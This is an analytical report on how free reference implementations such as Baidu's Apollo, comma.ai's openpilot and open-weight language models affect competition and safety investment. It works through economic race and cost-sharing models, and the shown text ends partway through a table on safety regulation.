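# Shared reference implementations and competition over AI safety

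## What is a shared reference implementation, and how could it affect competition over safety?

A reference implementation is a complete working version of a system that its maker publishes for others to copy, test against or build on. It is shared if anyone, including rivals, may use it. The Chinese search company Baidu publishes Apollo, a reference implementation for self-driving cars. The American start-up comma.ai publishes openpilot, software that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver watches the road. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other AI companies publish the trained parameters of language models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models.

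Companies in these fields compete, and safety work takes time and money. A free working system changes that competition because the weakest entrant no longer has to start from nothing. That entrant might build a safer product than it could have alone, but it might also threaten a leader that had been far enough ahead to be careful.

The term "reference implementation" comes from technical standards. *Reference Implementation*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an implementation that serves as the "definitive interpretation for the requirements" in a standard. Engineers use one to check that the standard can be built, to validate their test tools, and to see whether other implementations work together. A reference implementation may or may not have the quality of a commercial product, which matters for safety. The term is also used more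 loosely for a working system without a written standard. For example, Baidu's Apollo documentation offers partners software and certified "reference hardware" as a template for their own vehicles.

The baseline is the level of capability and safety that anyone gets by using the shared system unchanged. The safety floor is the lowest level of safety among the systems actually in use. An excellent baseline does not raise the safety floor if even one developer keeps selling a less safe system.

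### Standards, data, services and code

A written standard describes what a system must do but leaves readers to build it themselves. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, openpilot's steering limits follow two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and a car steering at the maximum allowed takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A rival working only from the standards would still have to write and test its own code, whereas copying openpilot would give it a working limit the same afternoon. The Open Group, a standards consortium, recommends executable versions of its own standards for much the same reason, since a standard is useful only if people implement it and working code helps them do so faster.

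A company that receives a dataset of driving recordings must still build the software that recognises obstacles, plans a path and works the pedals. A customer of a paid service gets the capability without possessing the system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of access to AI models. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come chat applications, then interfaces through which a customer's program sends requests (APIs), then models that users can download. A company that rents access through an API can watch how customers use the model and can cut them off. *Open-weight AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) puts three providers' share of API use by US enterprises at roughly 88%, and presents downloadable models as shared infrastructure that would reduce dependence on those providers.

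*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open-weight when its developer releases the trained weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Few models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. For safety, this means that a downstream developer can usually change a model's behaviour but cannot inspect the material that produced it.

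The licence determines what a recipient may legally do. Comma.ai releases openpilot under the MIT licence and Baidu releases Apollo under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people modify and sell the software with few conditions. Licences for language models vary more. According to *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026), DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while the terms of Moonshot's Kimi K3 require companies that serve the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separately.

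A fork is a modified copy of a project, developed separately from the original. The people who make the shared system are upstream, and those who adapt or deploy it are downstream. CleanTechnica's *comma shows us how it designed its latest autonomous vehicle testing hardware* (2023) counted over 6,600 forks of openpilot. Many of those may be copies that nobody drives with, so the figure is a better measure of how easy openpilot is to copy than of how many altered versions are on the road.

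### Three systems and why their makers give them away

A company may give away an expensive system to increase demand for something else it sells. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky gives the standard explanation. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, as they buy petrol with cars. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains if its product's complements become commodities, meaning goods so alike that suppliers can compete only on price. Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s because it hoped to make money on server software. Spolsky also warns that free software still takes time to set up and learn, and that small differences between two programs can keep users from switching.

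Baidu announced Apollo in April 2017 and released the first code that July. NetEase's *Baidu Announces Project Apollo And Opens Up Its Autonomous Driving Platform* lists the promised software for perceiving obstacles, planning a path and controlling the vehicle, along with operating systems and development tools. The first release came with data for driving a fixed path in an enclosed area. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, called Apollo the Android of its industry, as Liao (2017) reported in *Baidu's Self-Driving Car Platform Apollo Will Be Open to Developers*. The comparison hints at the motive, but at launch Baidu had not specified how Apollo would make money, beyond plans to build cloud data services into it, according to Reuters' *Baidu Is Leading China’s Self-Driving Charge From Silicon Valley* (2017). By January 2018, Lu said the team had debated whether to focus on cars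 or services and had chosen services such as data and computing, according to Korosec (2018) in *Partner or Competitor?*. Baidu has since begun operating its own robotaxis, Apollo Go, which by Baidu's own count had given the public more than 20 million rides by February 2026. A company that builds a robotaxi on Apollo may therefore be competing with its supplier.

In 2016 George Hotz, comma.ai's founder, was about to sell a $999 driving device when the US road safety agency threatened daily fines if the company put untested technology on the road. Hotz cancelled the product and gave the technology away as openpilot (Zaleski 2017, *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*). On 30 November 2016 the company posted the code and hardware plans, which Fortune (2016) described as working with certain Honda and Acura models. Users today install the free software on its complement, a comma.ai device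 whose current version costs $999, and connect the device to one of the more than 325 kinds of car listed in *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*. Comma.ai also has reason to want many users because the software uploads driving recordings by default, and the company uses them to train better models (*openpilot Documentation*). Hotz also wanted to challenge competitors, telling Zaleski they would soon find that comma.ai was going to "open-source their whole business".

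Many companies publish open-weight language models. Users receive a file of weights, usually with the code to run it, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Lambert's timeline of these models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and runs through DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025 to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. The companies' motives differ. According to 李, Meta wants an ecosystem that does not leave it dependent on another firm, as it depended on Apple in mobile phones. Alibaba wants demand for its cloud, DeepSeek wants a reputation among developers, and Nvidia sells more chips when models are cheap. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) reports that these three companies were among those that signed a public letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

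A publisher that sells a complement to the free system wants as many people as possible to use that system. The publisher therefore has some reason to care about accidents, which would frighten users away, but much less reason to insist on a safeguard that users find annoying.

### The safety-floor hypothesis and the racing hypothesis

Without a shared baseline, a small team that wants to sell a lane-keeping system would write its own software, probably with little testing. With one, it can start from openpilot, which comma.ai tests automatically at every change and runs on ten devices that continuously replay recorded routes. If the team copies openpilot whole, it also gets a camera-based check that the driver is paying attention, which it might never have built. The safety-floor hypothesis is that a competent free baseline keeps weak developers from making something worse and spreads tested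 safety features to people who would not have paid for them.

Openness may also improve the baseline. Bengio and colleagues point out that releasing weights lets more researchers look for vulnerabilities, though they may not find them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models strengthen cybersecurity, as Combs reported, though Nvidia also profits when more people run models. But every developer who builds on a flawed baseline inherits its flaws, and whoever released it cannot make them install a fix. A free system may also be unfinished; comma.ai's documentation, for example, labels openpilot "alpha quality software for research purposes only".

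Under the racing hypothesis, a developer that is well ahead can delay a product for extra safety tests and still be first. Once a free baseline lets rivals start close behind, the same delay may lose the developer its lead. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a leader is only that far ahead, three months of extra testing uses up most of its lead. Rivals that start from the same system also need a way to stand out, and one of the cheapest is to remove safety features that irritate customers, such as an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away or a model's refusal to answer. The result would be a safety race, in which developers gain speed or market share by spending less on safety.

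This argument depends on customers not paying for safety. If buyers can see differences in safety and care about them, companies that have lost their technical lead might compete on safety instead. The argument also depends on the baseline helping rivals catch up. That is less obvious for a self-driving system than for a language model, because a company that has downloaded Apollo still has to fit it to a vehicle.

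The two hypotheses are compatible, because a free baseline can raise the safety floor and speed up the race at the same time. Suppose three developers have products that score 2, 5 and 9 for safety, and somebody publishes a baseline that scores 6. If the two lower-scoring developers adopt it unchanged, the floor rises from 2 to 6. The leader, with rivals now close behind, might then cut its testing and drop to 7. The floor would still be 6, and would fall only if somebody went below the baseline, for instance by stripping the shared system of its safeguards. But if the leader's system is by far the most capable, its drop from 9 to 7 could do more damage than the higher floor prevents.

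### Where a safety feature sits

Whether a baseline's safety reaches the people downstream depends a good deal on where its maker put it.

Some safety features are built into the core artefact, the thing that people copy. For example, a developer can train a language model's weights so that it refuses to help with crimes, or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these features automatically. Removing them takes deliberate work, though refusals can take little work to remove, since fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo them.

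Other features are in a separate component that a downstream developer can leave out. A clear example is a guard model, which screens another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, because the main model runs without it. A programmer can also disable driver monitoring in openpilot and keep the steering, although comma.ai's rules for forks forbid this. The code that enforces openpilot's steering limits is a borderline case, because it ships with the system but is in a distinct body of code that a programmer can find and edit.

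The remaining features belong to a service or device that the publisher controls. The provider of a closed model can monitor its users, close accounts and send a fix to everybody at once, but a file of weights includes none of these controls. Apollo has a similar gap because, according to the project's disclaimer, the open platform contains only source code for models, algorithms and processes, and cybersecurity defences are added at commercial deployment. A publisher can still use a service to influence what others do with its code, as comma.ai does when it threatens to ban non-compliant forks and their users from its servers. The threat's effect depends on how much its targets value the service.

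### What evidence would separate the hypotheses

Falling prices and new competitors are poor evidence for either hypothesis, because both predict them. Even if open-weight models have turned language models into a commodity, that alone would not show what happened to safety.

Copies of the reference implementation are more informative. If the safety-floor hypothesis is right, most of the forks and fine-tuned models that people use should still have the upstream safeguards, and the developers who adopted the baseline should have had something worse before, or have been about to build it. If the racing hypothesis is right, safeguards should be missing most often from the copies that compete hardest for users. Leading developers should also shorten their testing or relax their restrictions soon after a comparable free system appears, and do so more than developers whose products don't compete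 with it. Use matters more than the number of copies, because one fork without safeguards that ten thousand drivers use is more dangerous than a thousand such forks that nobody installs.

Measuring a release's effect on safety requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, not just a comparison of safety before and after. For openpilot, even this baseline is unclear. If Hotz had not published the code, comma.ai might have dropped the project, or it might have satisfied the regulator and sold the $999 device with the software locked. The release put new risks on the road compared with having no product, but compared with a locked product it mainly let users change the safety features, so its effect on safety could be different.

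Apollo's effect on rivals is also hard to isolate. Several leading figures had left Baidu's driving and AI teams by the time it announced Apollo, and at least two of them went to other self-driving ventures, according to NetEase. Knowledge was already reaching rivals, so Apollo does not explain all of their progress after 2017. The timing of releases is also not random. 李 observes that challengers open their models to catch up, which means that free baselines tend to appear when competition is already intense. If a study found leaders cutting corners after a release, the cause might be the competition that prompted the release.

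Such a study would need to estimate what AI policy calls the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing systems already pose. Bengio and colleagues regard marginal risk as hard to estimate, and warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase. Nobody can undo a release to test its effect, because a publisher cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

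Researchers can still make partial comparisons, either between forks and the upstream version of the same date or between companies that built on Apollo and companies that did not. Comparing forks with upstream is cleaner, because both versions share most of their code and operate on the same roads under the same regulators. The comparison between companies has a selection problem, because firms that choose a free baseline may have had the least safety expertise to begin with.

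## In theory, does a free baseline make a race more dangerous?

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of races in which developers can trade safety for speed. Most of these models don't include a free baseline, but a baseline would change factors they do include, such as the number of rivals, the gaps between them and the similarity of their systems.

### A careless winner and a common disaster

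The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins all the teams alike.

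A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The last case is the closest to a race built on published code, because rivals can inspect much of what the others are using. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by some gap and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − gap, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − gap. If it stays behind, it gets the value of the leader's success, which is (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

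s − gap ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ gap / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it sets s = gap / e, or s = 1 if the gap is larger than e. This matches the paper's formula, which is slightly optimistic because it gives the safest of several stable outcomes. If both teams have already cut safety further, the leader can get stuck anywhere between s = gap and s = gap / e, since raising its safety alone would lose it the race.

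If enmity is 0.8 and the gap between the leader and the runner-up is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If somebody then publishes a baseline that brings the runner-up to within 0.1 of the leader, safety falls to 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 and the risk rises to 87.5%.

The result depends on the baseline helping the runner-up more than the leader. If it raised every team's capability by the same amount, neither the gap between the top two nor the leader's safety would change. A baseline can also bring in new teams, and with more teams, the top two are likely to be closer. With an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.8, the paper's formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

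However, Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. Enmity would have to fall a lot to make up for the smaller gap. At a gap of 0.1, it would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 for the risk to return to 50%.

### A floor that nobody can trade for speed

The baseline modeled so far only narrows the gap, but a real one also comes with safety features. The extension below adds these features to the published model and is new in this report.

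Suppose the baseline gives every team a floor f, a probability of avoiding disaster that no team can give up for speed. Each team still chooses its tradeable safety s, and the winner avoids disaster with probability f + (1 − f)s, which the rest of this example calls survival. The runner-up now stays behind as long as

f + (1 − f)(s − gap) ≤ (1 − e)(f + (1 − f)s),

which simplifies to s ≤ gap/e − f/(1 − f). The leader also never has to go below s = gap, because at that point the runner-up can't overtake even by dropping all its tradeable precautions. The leader's tradeable safety is therefore

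s = max(gap, gap/e − f/(1 − f)),

capped at 1 as before. With an enmity of 0.8, survival works out as follows.

| Floor f | Survival at a gap of 0.4 | Survival at a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.09 | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.17 | 50.2% | 25.3% |
| 0.44 | 66.4% | 49.6% |

If a baseline cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 and brings no floor, survival falls from 50% to 12.5%. A floor of about 0.44 would bring survival back to 50%, but a floor of 0.17 would raise it only to 25%.

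If the gap stays at 0.4, as in the column for the larger gap, a floor of 0.09 makes disaster more likely because the teams use the added safety to go faster. The runner-up had been holding back partly for fear of causing a disaster itself. The floor lowers that risk, so the runner-up holds back less and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. In this range survival equals (1 − f) × gap/e, which falls as the floor rises. The leader stops cutting once its tradeable safety is down to the size of the gap, at a floor of about 0.09. Raising the floor further improves survival, but it takes a floor of about 0.17 just to get back to 50%. At a gap of 0.1 the dip in survival is tiny, and any floor above about 0.03 helps. At an enmity of 1 there is no dip, because a runner-up that gets nothing by staying behind was never holding back.

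All of this assumes that no team can trade the floor for speed. Suppose a publisher believes its baseline provides a floor of 0.44, but a developer can remove the safety features that provide it and gain as much in the race as it would by cutting any other precaution. Those features are then part of s, the floor is zero, and survival at the smaller gap is 12.5% instead of 50%. The floor also has to be in the winner's system. If the leader builds everything itself and wins, safeguards in the shared baseline don't protect anyone from the leader's mistakes.

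### What openness does to the prize

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, addressed publication directly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and continuously, and publishing algorithms and ideas. If all developers have the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier.

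Bostrom argues that the leader in a close race can't pause or accept a handicap without losing the lead. If a control mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished, a leader with a rival one month behind would have to give up first place to do that work. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can run the safe one and stay ahead. And in a large enough pool of near-frontier developers, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

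But openness could also make winning matter less. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, this corresponds to lower enmity. Bostrom points out that credibility is a problem, because a developer that can switch to secrecy later has not committed itself to sharing anything. Today's open-weight releases have this weakness, since a company can keep its next model to itself and a rival has no guarantee of sharing in the profits from it.

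Bostrom thinks that code released long before AI becomes dangerous might do little to tighten the final stage of the race, since the knowledge in it would have spread by then anyway. He also considers openness about safety techniques almost unreservedly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. The floor example suggests a small exception, since rivals can respond to a modest safety gain by taking more risk.

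### More rivals

The link between more competitors and more risk also appears in newer models built on different assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they spend more of it on speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

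In such a model, a free baseline would add firms and also save each firm money, which is roughly like giving every firm more resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm always speed up development, but that their effect on risk changes sign at the critical market size. With few firms, some of the extra goes into safety and the risk can fall. So a baseline might reduce risk in a market that stays small because chips or vehicles are expensive, and increase it in one where the release attracts many firms.

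*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of extra rivals. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, while the share it spends on safety stays at 5%. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

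Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. If three labs each decide for themselves, a lab requires a cut of 8.3 points, because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and would lose ground to its rivals. The required cut is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four. The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

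These calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The comparison also holds total industry hazard fixed when all labs spend the same share on research. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

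Gan also finds an offset like the one in the floor example. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. When safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so safety still improves overall.

### Closer rivals, and rivals with the same system

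Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race, and each lab's research would advance the shared frontier and increase the danger for everyone, including itself.

No shared reference implementation comes close to full openness. A company that publishes one model and develops the next in private gives its rivals a better starting point but leaves their incentive to race intact. Gan says the race returns if developers delay release or do research in private, or if work leaks to foreign rivals outside the theoretical model. Partial openness can therefore be worse than either full openness or full secrecy, because it narrows the gap between competitors without ending the race.

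Even a narrower gap need not be bad. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises on its own at a steady rate. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and they can develop only as fast as the threshold rises, which the paper calls pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

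In this model, a leader that slows down lets the follower catch up, and it loses less by giving up a small lead than a large one. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, the leader earns 0.345 per unit of its current profit by racing. By the same formulas, it earns about 0.370 by waiting for a rival 0.1 behind to catch up and then pacing alongside it. Pacing while a very distant rival catches up earns only about 0.333, so the leader would race. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because their teams choose once and one team wins everything, whereas the firms in this model can observe and respond to each other for as long as they survive.

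A small gap between the firms does not guarantee pacing, however. If the leader expects its rival to keep racing after drawing level, waiting for a rival 0.1 behind earns only 0.340, so the leader races. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. A published baseline shows firms where their rivals started but not what they have added in private. In this model, faster safety progress also favours pacing, so a baseline that speeds up safety research would encourage restraint, but one that only made powerful systems less hazardous could lead the firms to race again.

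Rivals that share a baseline are close in the race and also have similar technology, and Bostrom warns that copies of one system may all contain the same flaw. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies how such similarity affects when firms release products. In its model, two firms can each release a product now or test it first, and the one that releases early keeps a larger share of the market. This advantage is worth most when both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise there may be no rival to take customers from. Similar technologies are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe, so similarity strengthens the incentive to release too soon.

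When two firms' systems are nearly identical and laboratory tests are poor, the firms may also wait, because each would rather let the other find out on the road whether the technology works. Choi and colleagues note that their model applies to autonomous vehicles. It fits them better than a model of a race to one final disaster, because a car company can withdraw an unsafe product and pays for part of the harm itself. The relation between a supplier and the firms that build on its system needs another kind of model.

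### Does safety really cost speed?

In all these race models, more safety means less of something else that helps a developer win. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make it compete for resources, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can be safer only by waiting. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the argument in words: a company that spends less on safety moves up the expected ranking, which gives the others a reason to spend less too. None of these works tests whether the trade-off exists.

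Experiments with race games don't test the trade-off between safety and speed either, because it is built into the rules. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game in which an unsafe move advances a player by 1.5 steps and a safe move by 1. Such games can show how players respond to the trade-off. The models' unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players went from three to five, although some models kept poor track of the game. With human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind. If that held in industry, a baseline that helped stragglers catch up might make them more careful. The evidence is weak, because it comes from exploratory analysis of a short game in which the risk fell only on the player who took it.

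One more addition to the published race model makes it possible to calculate how much the assumption matters. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by k units instead of one. The leader's safety becomes gap / (k × e). With a gap of 0.1, an enmity of 0.8 and k = 0.25, that is 0.5, the same as before the baseline narrowed the gap. A baseline that makes the gap four times smaller therefore leaves the leader's safety unchanged if it also cuts the score lost per unit of safety to a quarter. Developers then have less to gain by removing the safeguards, so nobody has to stop them from doing so.

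Developers give up little by making their systems safe in the ways customers insist on. A reader made this objection to the race model in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, arguing that teams need their systems to be safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. A driving program that drifts out of its lane will not sell. But customers only punish failures they notice. They may never encounter a failure that happens once in ten million kilometres, and a model that helps criminals can still work well for its ordinary users.

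Some safety measures take a developer little work because someone upstream has already done it. A developer who copies openpilot, for example, gets its steering limits too, and would have to spend time to change them. But a developer who alters the system has to test it again, and if testing takes three months, a free baseline does not shorten that time.

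## Who pays for safety when many firms build on one system?

Suppose ten firms build on one free driving system and somebody finds a fault in it. A fix costs 6 and would save each firm 1 in accidents and lost customers, or 10 in total, so it is worth making. But a firm that pays for it alone loses 5. If all ten split the bill, each pays 0.6 and comes out 0.4 ahead, but a firm that refuses to pay gains the full 1 if the others go ahead. Up to three firms could refuse and the rest would still gain by paying, so every firm has a reason to try to be one of the three.

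In economics, a public good is a benefit that everyone can share without paying for it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian sorts reliability problems by whether the result depends on the total effort, the weakest effort or the best effort. Writing a fix for shared code is a best-effort problem, since one good patch is enough for everyone who copies it. But a firm that installs the patch protects only its own cars. If one bad crash would turn the public against all driver assistance, the industry's reputation depends on the firm that is slowest to update.

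A supplier that charges for the system can solve part of the problem, because firms will pay more for a safer one. Suppose a fix costs 6 and brings a total benefit of 10. The supplier will pay for the fix if it captures 70% of the benefit, which is 7, but not if it captures only half, which is 5.

### A supplier that charges for its model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much a company would spend on safety when it provides a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the model as a customer-service chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty, while the provider bears no direct cost.

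The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add to its own version. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents when n is 1. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs.

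The firm's own data counts fully towards n. The provider's data fits each firm's task less well, so Tsoy raises the amount of provider data to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider add as much to a travel agency's n as 100 of its own.

Tsoy solves the game from the last stage to the first. Each firm keeps adding data until another example would cost more than it saves, which gives a target of

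k = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of an example and A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. The firm subtracts what the provider has already contributed and supplies the rest. If its target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 40, it adds 60. If the provider's work is worth 70, it adds 30, and the product is no safer than before. Only when the provider goes past 100 does the customer get a safer product.

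A baseline with good safety features saves money for a firm that would have reached the same safety level anyway, without making that firm safer. Tsoy mostly assumes identical firms, but the same rule holds when firms differ, and the baseline then sets a minimum level of safety. If one firm's target is 30 and another's is 100, a baseline worth 60 raises the first firm to 60 and leaves the second at 100.

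Competition between the downstream firms tends to push their targets above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that cuts its accident costs takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. If ten firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cost reduction is worth seven times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry. With β at 1, each of the ten firms buys about 2.6 times as much safety as the industry optimum, compared with about 1.3 times when there are only two firms. But the industry optimum is a low standard because it leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

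Adding competitors doesn't keep making products safer, either. In a market of fixed size, each firm sells less as the number of firms grows, so it gains less from a lower unit cost. In the same example, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's target by about 38%, and the industry optimum falls faster.

The provider's incentive depends on how it charges. With a flat subscription, its share of each firm's gain equals its bargaining power. A provider with a bargaining power of 0.5 therefore gets half, like the supplier that gets 5 and doesn't make the fix. It gets even less if it charges per token (a word or part of a word that the model processes), because that raises each firm's running costs and reduces the firm's sales. With the ten firms above, the provider's share drops from 50% to about 33%.

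As long as the firms add safety of their own, the provider always does less safety work than would maximise the industry's profit. With a flat fee, a bargaining power of 0.5 and ρ at 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise that profit. This shortfall may raise costs without reducing safety, since the firms fill the gap themselves, each paying for training that the provider could have done once. Once the firms stop adding safety of their own, the provider may do too little or too much to maximise industry profit, because its fees also reflect what each firm would pay to keep up with its rivals.

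Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that more training data makes rarer. Tsoy's firms also pay for their accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. But if a chatbot helps someone defraud a stranger, the firm that runs it may pay nothing. For that kind of harm, b is close to zero, and so is the firm's target.

For shared systems, this model's biggest gap is that a firm can add to the provider's safety work but can't remove any of it. The firm would also have no reason to remove it, because Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI system less useful.

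### When access is free

Tsoy's main model covers a paid service, and an appendix covers open-weight models. If firms keep using the paid model when a free one is available, they can negotiate a lower fee. The provider still invests the same amount in safety, because the free alternative lowers the overall fee without changing how much an extra unit of safety adds to it. This counts against the racing hypothesis, but only while the provider earns enough to stay in the market.

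If firms use the free model itself, each trains it up to its own target and stops. Safety is then generally lower than with a paid provider, because nobody upstream does extra work that benefits every firm.

That result assumes that the publisher does no safety training beyond what the released model already had. We can infer from Tsoy's equations what would make a publisher do more. If the fee is zero, the publisher's bargaining power is worthless, so a fix that saves users 10 earns it nothing through the price. It will pay for the fix only if it gains at least 6 in some other way.

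Reputation may give a publisher a reason to pay for safety. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) assume that a developer who opens a model gives up fees but gains reputation, and gains more when the product built on the model performs better. They treat managing the safety risks of an open release as a cost. If a publisher's reputation depends more on benchmark scores than on accidents, it won't spend much on safety. Qiu and colleagues also find that developers generally prefer to stay closed when their models are already good enough to earn high fees, so the strongest system may not become the free baseline.

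Publishers can also earn money from complements, such as the devices comma.ai sells. A fix pays for itself if it sells enough extra devices. A publisher may also use the system on a large scale itself. If it runs seven times as many cars as a typical adopter, the fix saves it 7 and costs 6, so it will pay for the fix on its own. Baidu, which operates its own robotaxis, has this incentive. But a publisher that competes with its adopters may prefer to keep the fix for its own fleet.

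A free model may also attract more firms. When a provider charges a fee, more customers bring in more money for upstream safety, which can make up for the lower target at each firm. The publisher of a free model gets no extra money for safety unless the additional users bring it some other income.

Public money could also pay for safety. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, and calls for public infrastructure to provide and govern models beyond their first release. In the ten-firm example, a tax of 0.6 on each firm would pay for the fix and leave each 0.4 better off. Tsoy similarly suggests subsidizing the providers of paid models, partly through taxes on the companies that benefit.

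In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the system's provider doesn't change anyone's safety investment, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. A publisher that gives its system away can't do that, so it would have to make the system safer, accept the loss or stop publishing.

### How a weak duty can lower safety

A regulator could instead require a minimum level of safety from the firms that sell the final product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a requirement can make the product less safe.

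In the simplest version of the model, an upstream developer brings a system to some level of safety, and one downstream firm then raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so every extra unit costs more than the last. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. If they split it equally, each adds 0.25, and the product's final safety level is 0.50.

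Now suppose the law requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.49. The upstream developer can stop working on safety, leaving the firm to get from 0 to 0.49 alone. This costs the firm 0.240, which its half of the revenue, 0.245, barely covers. The upstream developer also earns 0.245 and spends nothing on safety, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The table applies the same formulas to other duties.

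| Duty on the downstream firm | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
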